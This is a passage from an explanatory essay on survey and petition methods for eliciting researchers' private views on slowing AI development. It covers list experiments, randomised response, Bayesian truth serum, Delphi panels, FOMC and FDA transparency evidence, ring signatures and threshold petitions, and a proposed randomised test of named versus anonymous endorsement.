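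But the crosswise model can show support where there is none. Suppose nobody supports a pause, and one respondent in ten is confused or bored and picks an answer at random. Then 75 per cent of the careful respondents and half of the random ones say "same", which makes 72.5 per cent overall. The formula gives (0.725 − 0.75) / (−0.5) = 0.05, or 5 per cent support. In 2017 Marc Höglinger and Andreas Diekmann tested the model with questions to which almost nobody could truthfully say yes, including whether respondents had ever had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. They found a substantial number of false positives. A study that assumes any higher estimate is more accurate would miss this error. The error matters most for rare opinions, since random answers pull every estimate towards 50 per cent.

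### List experiments

A list experiment hides a sensitive answer inside a count. Researchers randomly divide respondents into two groups. They show the first group four harmless statements, such as "I cycle to work" and "I reviewed a paper last month", and ask only how many are true. The second group sees the same four and a fifth, "My employer should stop training larger models".

If the first group reports 1.7 true statements on average and the second reports 2.0, about 30 per cent of the second group agree with the extra statement. The random split makes the groups alike on average in everything else, so the difference of 0.3 comes from that statement. Nobody can tell whether someone who answered "two" was counting the sensitive statement.

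The harmless statements also add noise, because people differ in how many apply to them. If individual counts typically vary by about 1 around each group's average, a survey with 500 people in each group has a standard error of about 6 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 42 per cent. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give a standard error of about 1.5 points.

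A list experiment can also fail when all five statements are true for someone, who must then either answer "five", which reveals their view, or lie. Researchers can make this rare by choosing harmless statements that seldom all apply to the same person. Respondents may also leave the sensitive statement out of their count, or the statement may change how they answer the others. For example, a person surprised by a question about their employer might answer the other statements more cautiously. Blair and Imai (2012), in *Statistical Analysis of List Experiments*, developed a test that can detect some of these problems from the pattern of counts.

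Blair, Coppock and Moore (2020) compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects. The results typically differed by less than 10 percentage points, and by close to zero for some subjects. A survey of a few hundred scientists could therefore easily miss dishonest answers, or appear to find them where there were none.

### A test against a real vote

Researchers rarely know the true answer to a sensitive question, which makes these methods hard to check. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro studied a case where the answer was known. In 2011 Mississippi voted on an anti-abortion amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found that 44 per cent of likely voters planned to oppose it, but 58 per cent voted no. The poll was accurate about everything else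 on the ballot, so many voters had apparently hidden their opposition to the amendment.

The team telephoned people listed in state records as having voted and asked about the referendum in several ways. For randomised response, they replaced Warner's spinner with a coin. Respondents tossed it privately and said "yes" if it came up heads or if they had voted for the amendment. Of those who answered, 68.5 per cent said yes. Heads should account for 50 points of that. The other 18.5 points came from the half who got tails, so about 37 per cent had voted for the amendment and 63 per cent against it.

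| Method | Estimated "no" vote (%) | Refused or said they didn't know (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40 | 19 |
| List experiment | 44 | 2 |
| Randomised response | 63 | 13 |
| Official result in the same counties | 65 | – |

The direct question was off by 25 points, and the list experiment was barely more accurate. Blair and Imai's test suggested that adding the referendum to the list had changed people's answers to the other items, or that some respondents had lied. The team also ran an endorsement experiment, in which they asked everyone to rate the state's governor but told only a random half that he had campaigned for the amendment. They interpreted lower ratings in that half as opposition to the amendment. The resulting estimate was close to the official result on average, but much noisier than the one from randomised response.

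Randomised response did well even though many people didn't follow the instructions. The team asked respondents how a practice toss had landed, and about 65 per cent of those who answered said heads, when about half should have. Some may never have tossed a coin. If so, the estimated "no" vote drops to 55 per cent, which is still closer to the truth than the estimate from asking directly. The design also had a flaw. Only someone who had voted no and tossed tails could truthfully answer "no", so that answer revealed the unpopular vote. In a survey of scientists, the coin toss should require some people to give the unpopular answer whatever they think, so that giving it doesn't reveal their view.

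The setting was also unusually favourable to indirect methods, because Rosenfeld and colleagues chose 19 counties where the "no" vote had been surprisingly high, expecting more people there to hide it. Where few people lie, indirect methods would still add noise but bring less benefit. Scientists might follow the instructions better than the average voter, since respondents with degrees reported heads somewhat less often than others (61 per cent against 67). But they could also resent being asked to toss a coin in a survey about their professional judgement. The telephone survey reached only about 5 per cent of its target voters, and rewording a question can't reveal the opinions of people who don't answer the phone.

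### Bayesian truth serum

Randomised response and list experiments give people less reason to lie. Drazen Prelec, a behavioural scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed a method in 2004 that rewards them for telling the truth, even when nobody can check what the truth is. He called it Bayesian truth serum. Respondents answer a question and also predict what percentage of the others will give each answer. They then receive a score for their own answer:

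information score = ln(actual share giving that answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

The geometric mean of two numbers is the square root of their product, and ln is the natural logarithm. The score is high for answers that are more common than people predicted.

Suppose 30 per cent of researchers say they support a pause. Half of the respondents had predicted 16 per cent and the other half 25, so the geometric mean of the predictions is 20. A "yes" therefore scores ln(30/20) = 0.41. For "no", the actual share is 70 per cent and the geometric mean of the predictions (84 and 75) is 79.4, so a "no" scores ln(70/79.4) = −0.13.

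Respondents don't know these numbers when they answer, but each has their own opinion as evidence. A researcher who supports a pause can reasonably infer that support is a little more common than her opponents assume, so she should expect the average prediction of support to be too low and "yes" to score well. By the same reasoning, an opponent should expect "no" to score well.

A second score rewards accurate predictions. For each possible answer, it multiplies the actual share by ln(predicted share / actual share), and then adds up the results. A perfect prediction scores zero, and every other prediction scores less. Someone who predicted 10 per cent support when the true figure was 30 would score

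0.3 × ln(0.1/0.3) + 0.7 × ln(0.9/0.7) = −0.15

Prelec proved that, in a large enough group, people maximise their expected score by telling the truth if they expect everyone else to do the same. He also assumed that people follow the rules of probability in treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think, and that those with the same opinion draw the same conclusions from it.

Pluralistic ignorance doesn't necessarily make the method fail. If everyone underestimates support for a pause, "yes" becomes surprisingly common and scores even better. The method fails if supporters think their view is rarer than opponents think it is. For example, a worried researcher who believes she is alone, while her colleagues assume half the laboratory is worried, would expect to score higher by lying.

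Bayesian truth serum doesn't hide anyone's answer, and a small reward won't persuade someone who fears losing their job to answer truthfully. In a 2012 study, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec therefore combined it with anonymity. They emailed 5,964 psychologists at major US universities and asked whether they had ever engaged in ten questionable research practices. The 2,155 who responded (36 per cent) each earned a donation to a charity of their choice. The researchers told some of them that the size of the donation would depend on how truthful their answers were, as judged by a formula published in *Science*. These psychologists didn't see the formula, so the study tested the effect of believing that it could detect lies.

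| Practice | Admitted it, ordinary survey (%) | Admitted it, reward for truth (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not reporting everything a study measured | 63.4 | 66.5 |
| Not reporting all of a study's conditions | 27.7 | 27.4 |
| Presenting an unexpected finding as predicted | 27.0 | 35.0 |
| Stopping data collection early after getting the desired result | 15.6 | 22.5 |
| Falsifying data | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The reward increased admissions more for practices that psychologists found harder to defend, as we would expect if they were hiding those practices more. The increase for falsifying data could be chance because so few people admitted it, but the increases for stopping data collection early and for presenting an unexpected finding as predicted are too large to be chance, even allowing for the ten comparisons. Even the anonymous survey without the reward had therefore missed some misconduct.

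John and colleagues also asked respondents what share of the psychologists who had used each practice would admit it. If 2 per cent of a field admit to a practice, and respondents think only one in five of those who used it would admit it, the true figure should be about 10 per cent. This estimate depends on psychologists judging their colleagues accurately, and the 2022 survey of NLP researchers found that people can badly misjudge their colleagues. John and colleagues averaged this estimate with two others and concluded that about 9 per cent of psychologists had falsified data, more than five times as many as admitted it.

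Nobody knows the true figures, so the study can't show that the reward made the answers more accurate. In *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, Frank, Cebrian and colleagues (2017) used tasks where they knew what pattern of answers an honest group would give, and found that the method made answers more honest. But their participants, unlike a psychologist who had faked data, had little to fear from telling the truth.

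Wording can matter as much as any reward. John and colleagues asked 133 people at a conference about 25 practices. Those who could answer only yes or no admitted to 3.8 on average, while those who could choose "once or twice", "occasionally" or "frequently" admitted to 6.0. People who had done something once apparently didn't think it deserved a "yes". Similarly, a researcher who is mildly worried about AI may say no when asked if they are worried, but tick "slightly" if it's offered.

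### The Delphi method

The Delphi method protects experts from one another's influence. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed it in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute that advised the air force. In an early study, they asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple American arms production. The first estimates ranged from 50 to 5,000, but the final ones were much closer together.

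In a typical Delphi study:

1. Each expert privately sends the organiser an estimate and the reasons for it.
2. The organiser sends everyone a summary, usually the median, the range and the main arguments, without names.
3. The experts revise their estimates or explain why they haven't, and the process repeats for a few rounds.

A junior researcher can contradict a famous one without either knowing who the other is. The famous one can also change their mind without anyone noticing, which is difficult after a public statement. A talkative panellist doesn't get more attention than a quiet one, and the experts can still learn from one another's arguments, which an ordinary survey doesn't allow.

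Delphi is confidential rather than anonymous by the definitions used here, because the organiser usually knows who said what. Experts on a small panel may also recognise a colleague by a favourite argument. The feedback can add pressure to conform. An expert who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at 40 per cent and then sees a median of 5 may lower the estimate because the others gave good reasons, or only because 40 looks eccentric. The first-round answers are therefore a better record of private opinion than the final ones, but readers don't see them if the organiser publishes only the final consensus.

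### What experts say when others can see

All these methods take extra effort, which is justified only if experts answer differently when they are visible. Two changes in how expert committees work help test whether they do.

The Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates for the US central bank, the Federal Reserve. Staff had recorded its meetings since the 1970s, but members believed that the tapes were later erased. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that staff had kept transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish those and future transcripts with a five-year delay. Greenspan had warned that publicity would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

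Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, compared the four years before the change with the four years after it for the 19 members then serving. When debating what to do about interest rates, each member spoke 16 per cent fewer times per meeting and asked 29 per cent fewer questions, but used 30 per cent more words. That suggests more prepared speeches and less conversation. Off-the-cuff remarks and interruptions had been common before 1993, according to a column on the economics site VoxEU.

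Some of this could have other causes. The economy changed over those eight years, and staff began to lightly edit the transcripts, which may have removed short interjections. Hansen and colleagues therefore checked whether newer members, whose reputations were less established, changed more than experienced ones. They did in the policy debate, where they interrupted less, covered fewer topics and used less language associated with dissent. But newer members also cited more figures when discussing the economy, and their colleagues were more likely to take up their topics. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publicity made members more conformist but also better prepared, and that the benefit of preparation was probably at least as large as the harm from conformity.

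Researchers disagree about how much open dissent declined. In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan. John Woolley and Joseph Gardner reply in LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017) that disagreement was already rare and fell only slightly. They add that the study covered just three years on each side of the change and that new members were more moderate.

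The transcripts also show how often members' votes differed from what they said in meetings. In corrected figures for 1989 to 1997, Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, reports that voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan's proposed interest rate 11.8 per cent of the time, but cast only 7.5 per cent of their official votes against him. The committee announced votes soon after each meeting, while the discussion stayed secret for years. Counting only the votes would have missed at least a third of the disagreement. Meade suggests reasons other than fear: members may have cast dissenting votes only over large differences, or thought that frequent dissent would weaken the institution. Some scientists may sign a statement they only partly agree with for similar reasons.

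The second change concerns panels of outside experts who advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) on whether to approve new drugs. Until 2007, panellists usually voted aloud, one after another, so most had heard other votes before casting their own. The FDA then told panels to vote simultaneously. *Public and Oral Voting in FDA's Advisory Committees* (Urfalino and Costa, 2010) explains that the votes remained public. About 45 per cent of sequential votes were unanimous before the change, compared with 26 per cent of votes afterwards.

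*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) used the change to estimate how often panellists had followed one another. It concluded that about half were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that 9 per cent of sequential votes were cast this way. The second figure is lower because earlier votes usually agree with a panellist's own view or are too evenly divided to be persuasive. Some of these panellists may have sincerely decided that their colleagues knew better, which isn't preference falsification. But their votes still gave the FDA less information than it thought it was getting, because it was counting one person's judgement several times. The same can happen with an open letter if later signers rely on the judgement of earlier ones.

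Simultaneous voting doesn't remove the influence of the discussion beforehand. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior* examined non-unanimous votes by FDA panels on heart devices between 1997 and 2005. Members whose seats had them speak later were more likely to vote in the minority, even when everyone voted at once. A Delphi study would avoid this by collecting written opinions before anyone speaks.

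The FDA's reform stopped panellists from seeing one another's votes before casting their own, but drug companies, patients and colleagues could still find out how each person had voted. The fall in unanimity therefore shows how much panellists had influenced one another, but not how they would have voted in secret.

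## Anonymous signatures, conditional pledges and a test of the gap

Secret votes and coin tosses produce an estimate of what a field thinks. People who want to influence a government usually need something more definite, such as the number of OpenAI employees who endorse a specific statement. When people won't sign alone and by name, organisers can either publish signatures without names after checking that each signer belongs to the group (verified anonymous signatures) or withhold the names until enough people have signed (a conditional pledge).

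### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In February 2026 the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to lift its bans on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that kill without human oversight. After Anthropic refused, an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to refuse the same demands. The organisers, who said they had no ties to any AI company, invited staff of both firms to sign by name or anonymously, and checked that each signer worked there. They said they deleted anonymous signers' details within 24 hours.

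The letter accused the Pentagon of trying to divide the companies, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand", as quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The signers wanted to create "shared understanding", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. A verified count can provide some of this common knowledge without names, because a Google engineer who learns that 96 people at OpenAI have signed doesn't need to know who they are.

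By the evening of Thursday 26 February, more than 160 people from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI had signed. The total soon passed 450, and about half of those signers gave their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands for AI* reported 691 signatures from Google and 96 from OpenAI by Monday morning. Those signers were about 0.3 per cent of the workforce at Google's parent company and 1 per cent of OpenAI's, based on Axios's figures of nearly 200,000 and under 10,000 employees. However, most of Google's staff don't work on AI, and nobody has published how many people received the letter.

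The share of signers who gave their names was higher than among the NIH staff who protested in 2025 and lower than among the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*. Without the unnamed option, the letter would have had about half as many signatures at that stage, unless some unnamed signers would have given their names instead.

An unnamed signer had to trust that the organisers weren't collecting names for an employer or a government, that nobody would steal or subpoena the list in the first 24 hours, and that the organisers would then delete it. Until they did, the signature was confidential rather than anonymous. Checking signers' identities can also leave records elsewhere, such as a copy of a confirmation email on an employer's mail server.

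Readers also have to trust the organisers, who could check signers carelessly or invent them. Deleting the details protects signers but makes this problem worse, because no auditor can later recheck the unnamed half of the list.

### Proving membership without giving a name

Cryptography can remove much of the need for trust. In 2001 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Yael Tauman Kalai introduced the ring signature, which shows that someone in a particular set of people endorsed a text without revealing which one. Suppose 500 researchers each have a secret key and a matching public key in a staff directory. One of them feeds the text, her secret key and all 500 public keys into a program, which produces a signature. Anyone can use the public keys to check that one of the 500 made it, but nobody, including the organiser, can work out who. The other 499 don't have to cooperate or even know. An older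 method, the group signature, lets a manager identify signers, so it would be little use to someone who fears the manager.

With a basic ring signature, one researcher could sign fifty times and look like fifty people. *Coconut* (2018) describes a system that uses anonymous credentials to prevent this. An anonymous credential lets you prove your age to a barman without revealing anything else, whereas a driving licence also shows him your address. Such credentials are already in wide use. *Anonymous credentials*, a primer on a cryptography blog, notes that Cloudflare and Apple use one such system.

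In a Coconut petition, several authorities check a person's identity and certify a private key that they never see. When the person signs, their computer uses the key to make a tag for that petition, along with a proof that the tag comes from a certified key. The petition rejects any tag it has already received, so nobody can sign twice. The same key produces a different tag for every petition, which stops anyone from linking a person's signatures across petitions.

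According to *Coconut E-Petition Implementation* (2018), a dishonest authority could leak only who was eligible to sign, not who signed. This protects signers well in a country, where every citizen is eligible. At a company, perhaps only people who intend to sign would apply for a credential, in which case a list of applicants would be nearly a list of signers. To avoid this, the organisers would have to give everyone a credential, or issue credentials for a routine purpose such as conference registration.

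Another approach uses an account people already have. *StealthNote* (Lisa A., 2025), a post for the blockchain network Aztec, describes an app that lets employees post messages anonymously as members of their company. The app uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

1. The employee signs in with Google, which returns a digitally signed token. The token contains the employee's name, email address and company domain, plus a short fingerprint computed from the message.
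2. The employee's browser produces a proof that it holds a token with Google's valid signature, that the email address belongs to the company's domain, and that the token contains this fingerprint.
3. The app publishes the message, the domain and the proof. The name and address never leave the employee's device.
4. Anyone can check the proof against Google's public key.

The app's operators then have no names to leak, but Google might be able to identify who wrote a message. It issued the token, so if it kept a record of the fingerprint, it could match that record to the published message. Google employees would then be identifiable to their own employer. The proof also shows only that someone has a company email address, and recruiters and contractors may have one as well as researchers. A petition built this way would need something like Coconut's tags to stop people signing repeatedly.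 Most signers couldn't check the software, so they would be trusting cryptographers instead of organisers, though any cryptographer can inspect published code.

### Names that appear only together

Anonymity doesn't help a scientist who is willing to be one of 200 named signers but not one of five. In *Information Escrows*, Ayres and Unkovic discuss a similar problem among people with an accusation to make, which they call the "first-mover disadvantage". They propose a trusted intermediary who passes information on only under conditions set beforehand. For example, a victim of sexual harassment could lodge a complaint that the intermediary forwards only if someone else accuses the same person.

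The same device could have helped the ten people in Kuran's original example, where one person opposed the government openly and eight others were waiting for enough people to go first. Suppose each of the ten secretly gives an intermediary a signature and the minimum number of names they would require on the list, including their own. Person 2, who needs two others to speak first, would accept a list of three, and person 9, who needs eight, would accept a list of nine. The intermediary publishes the largest group whose members would all accept a list of that length. Persons 1 to 9 therefore appear together, although nobody's opinion or threshold has changed.

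An organiser who sets one threshold for everybody has to guess the right number. If the threshold is nine, the same nine people sign and their names become public. If it's ten, the petition fails by one signature and the public still sees a single opponent.

An intermediary who holds the names can leak them. *SeCritMass* (Breuer, 2024), a design for "threshold secret petitions", uses encryption to avoid relying on any one person. The system encrypts each signer's identity and splits the key to the whole list into as many fragments as the petition needs signatures. Each new signature releases one fragment.

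In a toy example, a petition needs three signatures and its key is a number from 0 to 99. The fragments are 31, 85 and 26. They add up to 142, and the key is the last two digits, 42. Someone who has only the first two fragments learns nothing about the key, because the third could be any number from 0 to 99, and so the key could be too. After the third signature, anyone can compute the key and read all three names. Real keys are far too long to guess.

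Breuer divides the remaining work between two groups. Validators check a signer's identity but don't learn which petition that person is signing. The others, whom he calls key rabbits, know the petition and release the fragments, but can't identify the signer unless enough of them collude. To suit people with different thresholds, an organiser could run several versions of the same petition. Someone content to be one of ten would sign the versions for 10, 50 and 100 names, while a more nervous colleague would sign only the 100-name version.

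An employer could exploit the scheme by setting up a fake petition to trap staff or by adding false signers to a real one. If 90 of the first 100 signatures were false, the other ten people would be named with far fewer real co-signers than they had asked for. A manager could also make an employee go through the signing process in front of them. If the system then added a new signature, that would indicate the employee hadn't signed before. Breuer suggests delaying publication by a random time, which gives partial protection.

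#### A conditional walkout

A proposal from May 2026, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, would apply this logic to a pledge much more demanding than a signature. Researchers would promise to stop working to make AI more capable for a set number of months if at least N employees of each frontier company made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The plan would start with a survey asking staff whether they would accept any version of the pledge. A website would then collect verified names, keep them confidential until the condition was met, and post running totals for each company under labels such as "Org. A".

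The proposer lists several obstacles and doesn't claim to have solved them:

- Organisers would have to reach enough staff and check where they work without alerting their employers. The proposer doubts that there is a "zero-risk way" to authenticate a work email address.
- The survey would probably need approval from an ethics board, and so a university or research institute as a partner.
- Participants could lose their jobs, and some couldn't afford even a few months without pay. In the United States, those on H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.
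- Researchers at Chinese companies might face government scrutiny as well.
- Staff who changed jobs would need to withdraw their pledges, which Breuer's scheme doesn't allow.

The condition may be the hardest part. The proposer names seven companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. If N were 100, and six companies had 300 pledges each while the seventh had 99, the pledge would not take effect even though 1,899 people had signed it. Leaving out the company with the fewest pledges would make the condition easier to meet, but some people might then refuse to join because a competitor could carry on.

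The proposer argues that a failed pledge would be useful too, because it would show that researchers are reluctant to act and that governments therefore shouldn't leave the industry to regulate itself. But a failure would show only that too few researchers were willing to walk out on those terms. A researcher on a visa might think the danger extreme and still not pledge. Conditionally signing a single sentence, with names released once 500 people had signed, would be a much smaller commitment and so a better test of whether researchers are waiting for one another.

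### A randomised test

People choose whether to use these tools, so the resulting lists can't show how many others stay silent because they would be named. The randomised comparison of named and anonymous requests described earlier could measure this, but nobody appears to have run it on AI researchers.

The organisers, ideally a university team with no position on AI policy, would start with a list that outsiders can check, such as everyone who published at the main machine-learning conferences in the past two years. They would invite 12,000 randomly chosen people from the list to endorse a sentence. They would also randomly assign each person to receive a named request (the team will publish endorsers' names), a confidential one or an anonymous one.

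Half of each group would see a mild sentence, "Governments should prepare now so that they can slow AI development if necessary", and the other half a stronger one, "Governments should slow AI development now". Comparing the halves would show how much a milder statement helps, as thezvi believes it helped *Pacing the Frontier*. The three requests and two sentences make six groups of 2,000.

The invitations would have to look identical until opened, and the answer options would have to include "I don't endorse this" and "not sure", so that the team could tell refusals from unread emails. The team would count results as a share of everyone invited, because some people might close the page on seeing that their name would be published. The promise to publish names must be genuine, or the team would be measuring reactions to a bluff. After answering, each person would predict how many of 100 colleagues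 who replied anonymously would endorse the sentence.

Suppose the mild sentence produced these invented results:

| Share of those invited (%) | Named | Confidential | Anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed | 12 | 24 | 30 |
| Didn't endorse, or not sure | 28 | 26 | 25 |
| Didn't answer | 60 | 50 | 45 |

The requests were assigned at random, so the 18-point gap between 12 and 30 per cent is due to being named, give or take about 2.5 points of sampling error. Only two in five of the people who would endorse the sentence anonymously would do so by name. The confidential group's results show that 6 points of the gap come from the team knowing who answered and the other 12 from publication.

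The predictions would show whether researchers misjudge one another. In the anonymous group, about 55 per cent of those who answered (30 of every 55) endorsed the sentence. An average prediction of 35 per cent would mean that researchers underestimate their colleagues' support, while one close to 55 per cent would mean that pluralistic ignorance couldn't explain much of the silence.

Suppose 16 per cent signed the stronger sentence anonymously and 4 per cent signed it by name. The 14-point drop from the mild sentence in the anonymous groups would come from people who objected to the stronger demand, since signing there carried no risk of exposure. Only a quarter of the stronger sentence's supporters would sign by name, compared with two in five for the mild sentence. If real results looked like this, public lists would understate support most for the strongest statements.

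#### What the 18 points leave out

The experiment measures the effect of being named but doesn't identify its cause. Anonymity removes several obstacles at once, as the table of reasons for declining suggests, so fear of an employer, dislike of publicity or dislike of the other people on the list could each produce the gap. The team could learn more by adding a group whose names would be published only if 500 people signed. If 22 per cent of that group endorsed the mild sentence, 10 of the 18 points would come from people who didn't want to be on a short list, whether from fear or because they thought it would achieve nothing.

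The gap also leaves out most of the field, since 70 per cent of those who received the anonymous request did not endorse the sentence. The 25 per cent who answered without endorsing it may have disagreed, been undecided or distrusted the promise. Nobody knows what the 45 per cent who ignored the request thought. If they all supported the sentence, private support would be 75 per cent rather than 30.

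Even 45 per cent is optimistic, because the surveys of AI researchers described earlier got replies from 4 to 17 per cent of the people they contacted. If only 15 per cent answered, anonymous endorsement couldn't exceed 15 per cent of those invited. The comparison between groups would still be fair, but it would mostly describe researchers who answer such emails. Any payments or reminders would have to be the same for every group.

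Most conference authors also don't work at the leading AI companies, whose employees may have more to lose. A separate sample of those employees would be harder to draw, since the companies don't publish lists of their researchers, but it could test the claim by Korbak and colleagues that their dismissal left former coworkers at OpenAI afraid to speak. If being named reduced endorsement by 30 points at OpenAI and by 10 at Anthropic, that would support their account of the mood at OpenAI, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

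### Is an unnamed count worth having?

Unnamed support carries less weight with many readers. A minister who sees Geoffrey Hinton's name on a statement can look up his work and ask him to explain his position, which is impossible with "researcher, name withheld". But reporters notice unnamed totals. *More than 1,000 Amazon employees sign open letter* (Paoli, 2025) reported a warning about the company's AI and put the number of signers in its headline, though all of them were unnamed. An organiser who needs both authority and numbers can publish a few well-known names beside a verified total, as *Pacing the Frontier* roughly did.

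An anonymous endorsement also carries no risk and takes little effort, so people may give it without much thought, and someone who will tick a box in private may not be willing to do anything else. More visible support is rarer. In March, Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* that more than 30 employees of the two companies, including Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, had filed a court brief supporting Anthropic. Nearly a thousand had signed "We Will Not Be Divided". The brief is better evidence of how far its signers would go, but it's a poor measure of opinion because it leaves out people who agreed but couldn't take the risk or were never asked. The ease of endorsing anonymously is a problem for readers who want to know what people will do, but less of one for readers who want to know what people believe.

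Some endorsements may be strategic. An employee might support a slowdown hoping it would bind a rival, or back an extreme statement to make the campaign look foolish. Cryptography can keep outsiders off a list, but it can't detect an insincere insider. Unlike an open petition, a random sample limits the damage, because nobody can volunteer for it or recruit friends, and one dishonest answer in a group of 2,000 moves the result by only 0.05 percentage points.

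Published totals can expose people in small groups however good the cryptography is, and the risk to anonymous signers grows when others sign by name. If seven members of a team of 12 sign by name and the published total is nine, the two anonymous signers are among the remaining five people, so a manager who guesses that any one of the five signed has a 40 per cent chance of being right. Organisers can avoid this by reporting totals only for large groups, as Vickers and colleagues did.

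A low total could discourage supporters, as any correction can when people have overestimated how many others agree with them. A conditional pledge with a public tally can discourage them in the same way each day the tally doesn't rise. Organisers might be tempted to publish only encouraging results, but readers who knew they were doing this would have to discount everything they published. The team running the experiment should therefore commit in advance to releasing its results whatever they are. If support for a pause is low, the public and the researchers are better off knowing, even if fewer people speak up afterwards.

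A count of opinions also doesn't settle how large the risk from AI is. If 30 per cent of researchers endorse a warning about extinction, all of them might put the chance at 1 per cent and think that enough to justify the warning. A thousand endorsements may rest on far fewer independent judgements, as on the FDA panels. The team could ask people for their reasons and estimates as well as their endorsement, which would at least give others something to check.
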